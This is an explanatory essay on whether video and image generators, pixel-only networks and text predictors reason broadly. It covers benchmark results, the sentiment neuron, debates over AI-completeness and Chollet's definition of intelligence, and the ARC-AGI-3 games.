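Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of reasoning, with six videos per case. Veo 3 could follow short paths with few branches, though not consistently, and almost always failed on long paths with many branches. They called such models "not yet reliable" as standalone reasoners.

Newer generators have improved on this only partly. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared nine of them on 27 visual tasks, multiplying a score for reaching the goal by a score for following the rules. A rule broken x times earns 1/(x + 1), so a video that reaches the goal but breaks one of four rules twice gets (1 + 1 + 1 + ⅓)/4, or about 83%. The best model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 51.0%, and Veo 3.1 averaged 32.0%. The benchmark includes a type of task only if at least one leading model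 solved a sample of it and at least one failed, so these figures do not measure how many visual problems the models can solve in general.

Some of the failures come from how the problem looks. In *Visual prompt engineering for video models*, Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026), a group that includes several of the Veo 3 researchers, tested models on drawings of a ball rolling down ramps into one of three buckets. Veo 3.1 predicted the right bucket 41.3% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Its accuracy rose to 59.3% when an image editor redrew the same scenes as photographs of a billiard ball and wooden shelves. Depth alone did not explain the gain, since versions with three-dimensional objects in unnatural textures helped most models little or not at all. Line drawings can therefore make a video model look less able than it is. Since the ramps were the same in both versions, the result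 also suggests that the model's ability to predict where a ball will roll depends on how closely the scene resembles its training videos.

A typical video generator is a diffusion model, which starts with noise in all the frames and removes it from all of them together over a series of steps. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) finds that the model makes its choices mainly over these steps, not from frame to frame. In a maze, the early steps show several possible paths at once, and later steps drop all but one. This finding weakens the comparison that Wiedemer and colleagues make between a video's frames and the written steps of a language model's reasoning. According to He and colleagues, the later steps mostly refine an early guess and rarely correct a wrong one. A mistake in the first rough version of a video will therefore usually survive into the finished one.

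### Image generators that mark objects and measure distances

Unlike solving mazes, outlining objects and estimating distances are tasks with established specialist software to compare a model against. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) continued training Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, with a small share of examples from such tasks mixed into its usual data. The resulting model, Vision Banana, gives every answer as a picture. To mark the cats in a photograph, it paints them in the colour the prompt names, and a program then collects the pixels of that colour.

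Distances need a colour code that a program can reverse. The researchers first turned a distance of d metres into a number between 0 and 1:

$$f(d) = 1 - \frac{1}{(1 + d/10)^2}$$

This gives 0.17 at one metre and 0.75 at ten, so nearby objects, which matter most to a robot, get a large share of the scale. Each value corresponds to a colour on a fixed path from black to white through several bright colours. Converting the colours back to values gives the distance at every point of the scene.

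Vision Banana did about as well as specialist models. On street scenes, the areas it marked overlapped with the correct ones by 69.9%, compared with 65.2% for SAM 3, a leading model for outlining objects. Neither had trained on that collection, and a specialist trained on it reached 84.2%. On four collections of scenes with known distances, an average of 92.9% of Vision Banana's estimates were close to the true value, against 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3. On one collection of driving scenes, however, it was much less accurate than an older distance model. For questions that required reasoning about which object to mark, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reasoning by first turning the question into a plain description of the object.

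This result depended on some extra training. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tested what Nano Banana Pro and other generators could do without extra training, using only prompts, on 500 examples from each of eleven collections. The table compares Nano Banana Pro with the best specialist in each test. The overlap scores are averages over pictures, and the distance error is the average error as a share of the true distance.

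| Test | Best specialist | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Objects described in a phrase, photographs (overlap) | 79.4% | 70.7% |
| Objects that take reasoning to identify (overlap) | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Objects in paintings (overlap) | 75.5% | 81.8% |
| Objects in manga comics (overlap) | 18.0% | 55.9% |
| Distances, indoor scenes (error) | 4.5% | 12.3% |
| Distances, driving scenes (error) | 10.2% | 17.7% |

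The specialists kept their lead on ordinary photographs, which resembled their training data, and one had even trained on the collection in the first row. The generator did better on paintings and comics, by a wide margin on comics. Specialists were also much faster. Depth Anything V2 processed 828 images a minute on one graphics chip, while Qwen-Edit-2511, the open generator that Di and colleagues ran on the same hardware, processed 1.5. Qwen-Edit-2511 came close to the specialists at estimating distances and beat them on the driving scenes, but its developers had included distance estimation in its training. Di and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies can rule out such training for the closed generators, including Nano Banana Pro. The comics are therefore the most convincing result, since outlines of objects in manga are unlikely to make up more than a tiny part of any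 generator's training data.

These results show that training a network on a broad task, producing pictures of almost anything, gives it visual abilities that a narrow recogniser lacks, but they involve very little reasoning in language.

### A question printed on a card

Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Pixel is All You Need* by printing the question in the picture. Each card had a question and an empty answer box, and the system had to return the same card with the answer written in the box. The accompanying text instruction was always just to complete the task on the card. The six kinds of task were copying a string, applying a rule to a word, finding a word in a short passage, answering a question about coloured shapes, arithmetic, and recalling facts such as the capital of Spain. A vision-language model transcribed the contents of the box without seeing the question,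 and an exact match counted as correct.

Most current generators have a text module, often a full language model, that turns the instruction into features, and a generation module that turns those features into pixels. Many also have a prompt rewriter, another language model that first expands the user's request. Chu and colleagues ran each system with only the fixed instruction, then with the rewritten prompt, which often contained the answer, and then with the same rewritten prompt with the answer deleted.

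| System | Fixed instruction | Rewritten prompt | Rewritten prompt, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (images) | 0.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| FLUX.3-klein (images) | 0.0% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| FLUX.2-klein (images) | 0.0% | 55.5% | 0.0% |
| LongCat-Image-Edit (images) | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| OmniWeaving (video) | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosmos3 (video) | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
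| Wan2.2 (video) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The last column is the important control because only the answer is deleted from the prompt. For the video models, the researchers ran this control only on arithmetic and facts, where the answer does not appear on the card. Differences in the middle column partly reflect how well each generator draws letters.

Commercial systems such as GPT-Image-2.5 answered 92% to 98% of the questions, but users cannot turn off the language model inside them. Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro lets users turn off its language-model rewriter. Given the same card, instruction and random seed, it scored 91.7% with the rewriter on and 0% with it off.

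A score of 0% with the fixed instruction doesn't necessarily show that a model can't do the task, because it may never have attempted it. The image models scored 0% even on copying, where the answer was already on the card, and most of the video models left the box empty in nearly every frame. Chu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four image generators on completed cards. The generators then copied new strings correctly 80% to 93% of the time, so they had learned to fill in the box. Their scores on arithmetic and facts stayed between 0% and 2%, even on cards from the training set. FLUX.3-klein wrote new words backwards, one of five rules it had practised, 92% of the time, but it never left off the first letter, a rule it had not practised. The fine-tuning was light, with about 19 passes over each card, though the researchers saw the same pattern with more data and larger adjustments.

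When the researchers used these systems' text modules, which are language models, as ordinary chatbots, the modules answered 86% to 88% of the reworded factual questions correctly. In Qwen-Image-2.1, the features that the text module passes to the generator also contained a strong hint of the answer. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the first piece of the correct answer was among the ten pieces that those features made most probable, yet the generator wrote none of the correct answers.

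Some developers now build on this division deliberately. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model works out what should happen in a video and writes explicit instructions, so that the video generator only has to draw it. This resembles attaching an image recogniser to a language model that does the reasoning, except that here the visual part comes last.

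### Networks trained on pictures alone

The card test leaves two explanations open. Pixels may be a poor medium for reasoning, or current generators may not have been trained to reason in pixels, since developers train them to draw what a text prompt describes. To distinguish between these explanations, Chu and colleagues trained models from random weights with no text module. The models had between 7.6 million and 458 million weights, which is small by current standards.

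Each problem is a grey canvas of 192 by 192 pixels, or slightly larger for word problems. Questions appear in a single fixed font, and the bottom two rows are for the answer. The network works in a similar way to other generators, by removing noise. In training, a program mixes the finished canvas y with random noise ε:

$$x_t = t\,y + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

At t = 0, x_t is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the finished canvas. The network receives the question canvas and x_t, and estimates the finished canvas, ŷ. To answer a new question, the program starts from noise and moves each pixel at speed (ŷ − x_t)/(1 − t). If a pixel has the value 0 halfway through and the network's estimate for it is 1, the speed is 2, which would take the pixel to 1 by the end. The program does this in 10 or 30 small steps, updating the estimate at each one. Another program then marks the answer by comparing each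 character in the answer rows with the shapes of the font, so the marking doesn't use a language model either.

The researchers trained the models in two ways. In direct answering, the network turns the question canvas into the finished one in a single pass. In frame-by-frame reasoning, it writes one step of the working on the canvas, takes the new canvas as its next input and only memory, and repeats this until an answer appears in the box.

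In a task called Compute Then Paint, for example, the canvas has three irregular regions, labelled A, B and C, with some dots in each, and a question such as "paint where dots = 7-2". The first frame adds "7-2=5". Each of the next frames circles one dot and updates a running count, until the canvas shows "A5 B1 C3". Later frames mark A with a plus and the others with a minus, copy the letter A into the answer box, and paint region A. A problem takes 17.7 frames on average.

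The table shows the share of new problems that models with 130 million weights solved after the same number of training steps.

| Task | Direct answer | Frame by frame |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 33.2% | 88.3% |
| Three-step word problems | 1.2% | 78.6% |
| Trace two curves, then add the numbers they reach | 17.0% | 49.2% |
| Compute Then Paint | 29.2% | 98.1% |

The direct score on Compute Then Paint is about what painting one of the three regions at random would get, and training four times as long raised it only to 31.1%. The frame-by-frame model had to get both its written working and the painted region right. If its errors were independent, its 98.1% success rate over an average of 17.7 frames would mean that roughly one frame in 900 contained a mistake that caused failure.

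Frame-by-frame accuracy on word problems also rose with model size, from 3.7% with 7.6 million weights to 47.8% with 33 million and 78.6% with 130 million, while direct answering never got much above 1%.

Besides extra computation, the frame-by-frame models had the advantage of training on every step of a correct solution, while the direct models saw only the final canvas. The gain therefore shows that a network can learn and carry out a procedure in pixels when it is shown the steps, but not that it would discover the procedure by itself. *ViDecide* (2026) reports a related result for ordinary video generators. Fine-tuning one to build a puzzle solution frame by frame, with each frame depending on the earlier ones, let it solve 77.9% of the puzzles in a game called FlowFree. Two video models that other researchers had tuned on reasoning tasks solved 11.3% and 7.7% of the full set of multi-step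 puzzles.

### Scaling and reinforcement learning

Language models improve predictably as they grow, following a power law, and Chu and colleagues looked for the same pattern. They measured the per-step error L, the share of next frames that contain a mistake when the network starts from a correct canvas. For a network with N weights on the text tasks, it fits

$$L(N) = 49.6 \cdot N^{-0.360}$$

Under this formula, doubling the size of the network cuts the error by about 22%, and halving the error takes a network about seven times as large. The researchers fitted the curve to the four smaller sizes, up to 130 million weights, and used it to predict the error of the largest, which was about 3.5 times larger than the next largest. The predicted error was 3.81% and the measured error was 3.74%. On tracing curves, the error was 8% higher than predicted. These are good predictions, but they cover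 only one further size. Random variation between training runs alone could have moved the first comparison by more than 20% in either direction.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a network to favour outputs that earn a reward, raised accuracy further. The researchers had the network attempt each word problem eight times and gave a reward of 1 for an exact answer, plus a little for each correct character. They then adjusted the weights to make the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely. Accuracy rose from 23.7% to 84.6% for a network with 130 million weights, compared with at most 39.0% when ordinary training continued with the same amount of computation.

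The starting figure of 23.7% is far below the 78.6% in the table for a network of the same size, probably because the starting model had trained on solutions that packed up to three operations into one frame, while the earlier model had learned a slower procedure. On arithmetic expressions, reinforcement learning undid this habit, and the average solution grew from 3.36 to 4.01 frames. A good part of the improvement may therefore come from returning to smaller steps. Still, the network found this better way of working from rewards alone.

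### What the training data contained

These results show that a network can learn to read, calculate and write using only pixels, so the failure of current generators on the printed cards must come from how developers trained them rather than from the medium. This is not very surprising, because a picture of text in one fixed font contains the same information as the text. A pixel model must first learn to recognise the characters, but decades of character recognisers have shown that this is a small extra task for a network of this size.

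The tests are much weaker evidence of how broad abilities arise, because a program generated the training and test problems by almost the same rules. Each word problem starts with 2 to 60 objects, and each sentence adds some, removes some, or multiplies or halves the total. The training set used made-up names and the test set used real ones, but the problems were otherwise of the same kind. The factual questions concerned 300 people to whom the researchers had assigned a city, a job and a mother, and each individual fact was in the training data. Questions that combined facts, such as the city of somebody's mother, appeared in training for half of the people and in the test for the other half. The network therefore had to join two facts in a new case, which takes more than memorising answers, but it had been trained on the same kind of question about other people. Some of the arithmetic tests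 went beyond the training data by using up to eight operations instead of at most four.

In Chollet's terms, most of this is local generalisation, which means handling new examples of a known task. Chu and colleagues trained their network from random weights, with arithmetic in the objective from the start, so it learned to read and calculate together rather than growing from a recogniser into something broader. It also learned little language, since its sentences follow a few templates and it could not answer questions outside its ten types of problem. PIXEL had learned from billions of words of real English, but it only filled in gaps in text.

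The Veo 3 experiments are stronger evidence on this point, because Google had not built the model to solve mazes and Wiedemer and colleagues did not train it further. Its training videos may well have included people solving mazes, but solving unseen ones from a prompt is still wider transfer than anything in the pixel-only experiments. However, Veo 3 takes instructions in words, so it is not a purely visual system. Its successes are also mostly with movement, shape and colour, which are what videos show.

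A video model can do well on puzzles and still fail the card test. MiniMax-H3 scored 50.6% on the rule-based puzzles of He and colleagues, the best of the nine models, yet it answered only 1.4% of the questions printed on cards. In the puzzles, a text prompt gave the rules and the answer was a sequence of movements. On a card, the model had to read the question from the picture and write the answer, which its training did little to reward. The card test therefore doesn't refute the maze results, but it makes it hard to credit a generator with verbal or arithmetic reasoning when a language model could have supplied the answer first.

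To find out whether a purely visual system can develop reasoning it wasn't trained to do, researchers would have to combine the two approaches by training a model without any text module on a broad range of pictures, video and printed pages, and then testing it on kinds of problems missing from that material. The closest earlier work that Chu and colleagues cite is a pair of small models from 2024, PIXAR and PixelGPT, which learned to continue a printed text one image patch at a time. Their objective was still to predict the next piece of text, though in visual form.

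## Text prediction and the claim that a hard enough task produces broad ability

Chu and colleagues included arithmetic in the training of their pixel networks, and the networks learned it. But networks trained to predict text have gained abilities that nobody wrote into the objective, and they are the best evidence that one simple task can lead to broad competence. In an early, well-studied case, a network learned to tell praise from complaint while predicting the next character of shopping reviews.

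### Predicting the next character

A next-character predictor goes through a text from left to right and, after each character, gives a probability to every possible next one. For a text of T characters b₁ to b_T, training lowers

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(b_t \mid b_1, \dots, b_{t-1})$$

The network's loss is its average penalty per character, in bits. The penalty is 0 bits for a certain and correct prediction, and 8 bits for one that spreads the probability evenly over the 256 values the network can output. The text needs no labels because it already contains every answer.

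Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a predictor of this kind on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion characters. They used an LSTM, the recurrent design found in many text recognisers, with a single layer of 4,096 units. Each unit holds one number, which the network updates after every character. Training took a month on four graphics chips and reduced the penalty to 1.12 bits per character, which is what a model would get if it gave the right character a probability of 46% every time.

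The researchers then froze the network and tested its features on a task it had not trained for, deciding whether a sentence from a film review was favourable. They ran the network over each sentence, took the 4,096 numbers it held at the end, and fitted a weighted sum of them to labelled examples. The resulting classifier labelled 91.8% of the sentences correctly, compared with 90.2% for the best earlier system, a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it matched an established text classifier trained on all 6,920 labelled sentences using only 11 of them, and matched the best earlier system using 232.

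### A single unit that tracked sentiment

While fitting the weighted sum, the researchers noticed that it relied on surprisingly few units. One of them took high values on favourable text and low values on unfavourable text. To test this unit alone, they classified full-length film reviews by applying a single threshold to its value. This was 92.30% accurate, against 92.88% with all 4,096 units. The unit's value also changed as the model processed the text. In a sentence complaining that nearly all of something "got lost in the film", it fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence.

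A unit can track sentiment without affecting the network's predictions, so Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the unit's value at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews, drawing each character from its own predictions. At +1 the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 lines such as "A waste of time and money", which shows that the unit affected its predictions. Some of the negative reviews still contained favourable sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

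*Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a critical re-test of the sentiment unit, found that removing the unit barely affected a classifier and sometimes improved it, and that 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment unit alone. Those 100 units came from the same trained network, which suggests that sentiment was spread widely through it. This weakens the claim that one unit was special more than the claim that the network had learned sentiment.

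Sorting reviews by sentiment is a modest ability, since a classifier that counts words and short phrases got 91.87% on the same film reviews. Radford and colleagues also didn't test an untrained network of the same design, which might have done fairly well. However, random weights would not explain the result of setting the unit by hand, and the training objective did not include sentiment.

### Why predicting reviews teaches sentiment

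The researchers call it an open question why sentiment appeared in such a neat form, but they think it probably helps prediction because it is such an important part of a review. For example, suppose that half of all reviews are favourable and that a review has reached "I am very". In a favourable review, the next letter is h, for "happy", with probability 0.6, and d, for "disappointed", with probability 0.05. In an unfavourable review, the two probabilities are swapped. A network that does not track sentiment can only give each letter the average probability, 0.325, so its loss is 1.62 bits when the next letter is h. A network that has identified the review as favourable has a loss of 0.74 bits.

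A text predictor has only the earlier text to go on, so any knowledge that makes the next character less surprising lowers its penalty. A text recogniser gains little from such knowledge when the print is clear, and the one Sabir and colleagues tested used only about five characters of context.

### From reviews to text of every kind

The review network did worse on text less like product reviews. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a classifier that counted sequences of up to five words. Its accuracy rose by little more than one point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Radford and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about hospitality, location or atmosphere from product reviews. In another test, systems rated how closely two sentences were related in meaning, and many of the sentences described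 pictures, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The network's scores correlated at 0.792 with people's ratings, compared with 0.858 for an earlier network trained on books.

OpenAI proposed training on a broader range of text and did so with its next models. GPT-2, from 2019, learned to predict text from web pages on many subjects, and users could get it to do several language tasks through the prompt alone, without changing its weights. GPT-3, from 2020, was more than a hundred times as large and could do many tasks given a few worked examples in the prompt.

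By 2026, successors to these models were doing research mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and says the model has already helped solve long-standing open problems. Text prediction alone didn't produce GPT-6 Astra, since OpenAI credits its work on reinforcement learning and alignment as well as on pretraining, which for models of this family means mainly learning to predict text. The reinforcement learning often uses narrower tasks, and how much training on them improves ability at other tasks is a separate question.

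Results on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles give a rough idea of how much the later training matters. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet, who created the benchmark, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then OpenAI's o3, which had much more reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The comparison is imperfect because o3 had also trained on the public ARC puzzles. Still, the small gain from four years of bigger and better predictors suggests that prediction alone was not enough. Reinforcement learning alone would not have been enough either, since a network that starts from random weights would almost never write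 an answer worth rewarding.

### The argument from a demanding objective

People who expect broad ability from text prediction usually rely on something like this argument:

1. To predict text well, a network has to model whatever produced it, such as the writer's mood, the events described or the calculation being carried out.
2. Training finds such models and does not settle for cheaper tricks.
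3. The text covers so many subjects that the models add up to broad ability.

The claim that good prediction requires a model of the source is strongest where simpler methods fail. For example, a text might give the product of two six-digit numbers. There are about 810 billion such pairs, more than 20 times the number of characters in the Amazon reviews, so a network could not have memorised all the answers from a corpus of that size. To predict the digits reliably, it would have to do something equivalent to multiplication. Most text is easier to predict. Word counts predict a good deal, and we cannot tell from a penalty of 1.12 bits per character how much of the network's success came from sentiment or grammar and how much from common phrases. The argument therefore applies to the limit of very good prediction and is weaker for networks that predict only moderately well.

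Text prediction also rewards copying a writer's mistakes. In a child's homework, the best guess for the answer to a sum may be a wrong number. A good predictor of all text therefore has to model careless writers as well as experts, and what it writes depends on which kind of writer the prompt suggests. This may be one reason later training adds so much, since it can make the model favour expert answers.

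Whether training finds these models depends partly on how much they reduce the loss. Suppose one character in 100,000 is a digit in the answer to a long multiplication. Guessing among ten digits gives a loss of about 3.3 bits, so being unable to multiply adds about 0.00003 bits per character to a network's average loss. Learning spelling and common phrases reduces the loss much more, so training will presumably find those first. A small network, or one that trains briefly, may never learn to multiply. Whisper learned in a similar order, since it could transcribe English fairly well at a stage when it could hardly translate.

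The sentiment unit is good evidence that training can find a useful model of the source, at least for something as common as mood, but it does not guarantee the same for anything rarer. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes the opposite tendency, shortcut learning, in which a network learns statistical associations that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons, and argues that these shortcuts do not generalise well. The review network shows signs of one such weakness, because its features depended mostly on the last few sentences of a long text.

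Much of a language model's broad ability comes from the breadth of its training data. The review network had the same objective as GPT-2, apart from the size of the pieces of text it predicted, but it remained a specialist in reviews, while GPT-2 became broader because its text was broader. If the training objective includes the data as well as the score, GPT-3's objective was narrow only in the form of its answer. A digit classifier's objective is narrow in both its data and its answers, so the success of language models gives little reason to expect that more digits would make it broad.

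### The letter "a" and AI-complete tasks

The argument depends on people being able to tell which tasks are demanding, and the history of character recognition suggests that they often can't. In essays from the early 1980s, later collected in *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter claimed that the central problem of AI is to say what the letter "a" is. People recognise an "a" even in very odd typefaces they have never seen. Hofstadter thought this took the same flexible use of concepts as other thinking, and so could not be separated from the rest of intelligence.

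Other researchers made similar claims about other tasks. Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for problems that would require general intelligence, and Erik Mueller explained in his 1987 doctoral thesis that the term meant a solution to any one of them would solve all the others. Before 2013, people commonly counted computer vision and natural language understanding among these problems.

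The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", which has a precise meaning in the theory of computation. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to the class NP and a fast procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it, so a fast solution to one gives a fast solution to all. Mathematicians prove this for each problem. AI-complete problems generally have no such proof, because most of them have no exact definition and nobody has a procedure for turning a driving problem into a problem about letters. Calling a task AI-complete was therefore a guess about what it would require.

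The guess was wrong for everyday character recognition, since the recognisers that banks use for cheques, and those that read clean printed pages, do nothing else. Even recognising a new character from one example did not need general intelligence, since the 2015 program that modelled pen strokes matched people at it. Hofstadter could reply that these systems solve a smaller problem, because people recognise almost any "a" that a designer might invent, and can then draw a matching "b". In *Is Roman Type an Open-Ended System?*, a 1983 exchange with Hofstadter, Geoffrey Sampson raised a related doubt. If the letters in everyday documents vary only within limits, reading them doesn't require an open-ended concept of "a".

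The cheque reader's task and Hofstadter's are both called "recognising letters", but they require very different abilities. Mitchell makes the same complaint about benchmarks named for reading comprehension or language understanding, on which machines beat people in a narrow sense without having the named skill. A name can also make a task sound too small. "Predicting the next character" sounds much more modest than recognising letters in general, but models trained to do it on a wide enough range of text turned out to learn far more.

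### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that early successes are weak evidence of whether AI will eventually succeed. He took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, Dreyfus used it for the belief that research has followed a single path towards AI from the start, which would make even a trivial improvement to a program a step forward. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

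Mitchell applies this to the assumption that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, and gives three examples of systems people called first steps: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell sees common sense as the unexpected obstacle. It includes basic knowledge of space, time and causes, and the ability to form abstractions and draw analogies. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that nobody yet knew how to give machines common sense, and that deep-learning systems often could not transfer abstract concepts to new situations.

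The fallacy is real. A monkey that climbs a tree has made no meaningful progress towards the moon, and Cireşan and colleagues' letter reader was not a step towards a network that writes prose. But the argument shows only that early success is weak evidence of a path. Dreyfus needed a further argument to show that there is no path. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the computer scientist Seymour Papert mocked one such argument, that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In arguments of this sort, it is easy to mistake a limit of current machines for a limit of all machines.

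Among Mitchell's three examples, Deep Blue's methods led to nothing outside similar board games, whereas GPT-3's training method became the basis of models that now work on open mathematical problems. Calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence was therefore more accurate than Mitchell allowed. The difference was partly visible at the time, because GPT-3 could already do many tasks it wasn't designed for, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

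### Skill and the efficiency of learning

Chollet's 2019 objection is more specific than Dreyfus's. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to acquire skills, no single skill can demonstrate it unless that skill is itself learning many new tasks.

Chollet's example of skill without general ability is a lookup table that stores every situation it has met with the right action. In a new situation, it repeats the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, the table could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would never improve, because that depends entirely on its fixed rule for what counts as similar. In 2019 Chollet thought deep-learning systems were conceptually much like this. He left open that they might turn out to do more, but said that high skill could not show this and that researchers would have to measure how much built-in knowledge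 and experience a system needed to learn something new. He also saw no clear path from a specific skill such as chess to general abilities.

This objection is stronger than it first looks when applied to text prediction. If a predictor is trained on nearly everything people have written, its training text contains a near match for most questions, so a good answer may show only that the lookup table is very large.

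Critics have questioned whether learning efficiency is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts it as one manifestation of intelligence and doubts that the whole idea reduces to it. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) distinguishes between what a system can do and how efficiently it is learning, which it defines as

$$I_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta C_u}{W_{\text{diss}}}$$

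where ΔC_u is the useful structure that a system gains during a period of learning and W_diss is the energy it uses up in doing so. A trained system that no longer learns has ΔC_u = 0, so its learning efficiency is zero, although it may still be very competent. On this account a frozen language model can have intelligence that Chollet's measure would miss. The same reasoning would credit a digit classifier with a little competence too, so breadth still has to come into the judgement somewhere.

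*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to the test Chollet built on this definition because its abstract puzzles might measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### What happened when the puzzles became games

Chollet's definition had the advantage that it could be proved wrong, and in 2026 researchers got a fair test of his claims about deep learning. Progress had been slow until then. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles.

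In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and even the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

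In ARC-AGI-3, a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%, so trying everything scores almost nothing. People could solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game, with a program that people had written for the purpose, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet's account predicts this result, since the engineers had supplied the ability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the next models failed. In one game, GPT-5.5 recognized that the board worked like a mirror, but it kept considering other games such as Tetris and Pong and never used that insight to make a plan.

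According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that spring that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence. ARC Prize's *Results* shows scores rising from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November, with models from Google and Anthropic above 97% by then.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in a set-up that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Unlike the program written for Claude Opus 4.6, this second set-up gives the model a better memory but no strategy for any game. With it, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It kept track of each game in its own compact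 notation, listing objects, rules and planned moves. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games, and it reports that this expectation was wrong.

The best models learn each game in context, as the Omniglot networks learned new characters, but over a far wider range of tasks. A lookup table could not do this. Chollet's distinction between skill and learning has held up well, but the 2019 view that deep learning only matches new cases to stored ones no longer fits these models.

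Counting actions measures only what a model learns during the game, but Chollet also wanted to account for what it already knows. GPT-6 Astra was trained on far more text than any person could read. The games limit this advantage by relying only on basic knowledge that people have from childhood, but developers had known the benchmark's format for months and could have trained their models on similar games. The result is therefore good evidence that the model learns new games quickly, but much weaker evidence about how much practice it took to reach that speed.

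ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was still lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Mitchell's position has weakened more. The claim that deep learning could not carry abstract concepts into new situations is hard to maintain for systems that work out the rules of unfamiliar games faster than most people. In March 2026, before these results, KPCW's *AI sounds smart but still doesn't understand* (2026) summarised Mitchell's view that current systems have "jagged intelligence", brilliant one moment and failing in simple ways the next, and that they lack common sense and grounding in the real world. Some models can still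 fairly be described as uneven. In June, Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reported a test of abstraction and prediction by Hector Zenil's group on which some newer language models did worse than older ones. The ARC games don't test grounding in the physical world, so they don't affect that part of Mitchell's objection.

Dreyfus's warning was about inference, and no test score can refute it. But his expectation that this kind of work would stall at common sense now looks much less likely to hold for language models than it did in 2012, when he wrote his history of the fallacy. A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 argued that language models have enough breadth and depth to count as generally intelligent by the standard people apply to one another. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replies that engineers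 built these systems to pass the very behavioural tests the commentary relies on, so passing them proves little. This objection has some force against conversation as a test, because prediction trains models to imitate human text, but less against a game the model has never seen, where there is no human text to imitate.

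## Narrow practice given to models that are already broad

After training a language model to predict text, developers usually train it further on much narrower tasks, such as competition mathematics, puzzles and short programming problems, hoping to improve it at other work too. In 2026 several research groups tested whether this works by training a language or vision-language model on one kind of task and measuring it on others. The training often improved results on the other tasks, but by very uneven amounts, and researchers have tested only some of their proposed explanations.

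### Practice with answers that a program can check

Much of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to one question, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common version gives attempt k, with reward r_k, the score

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

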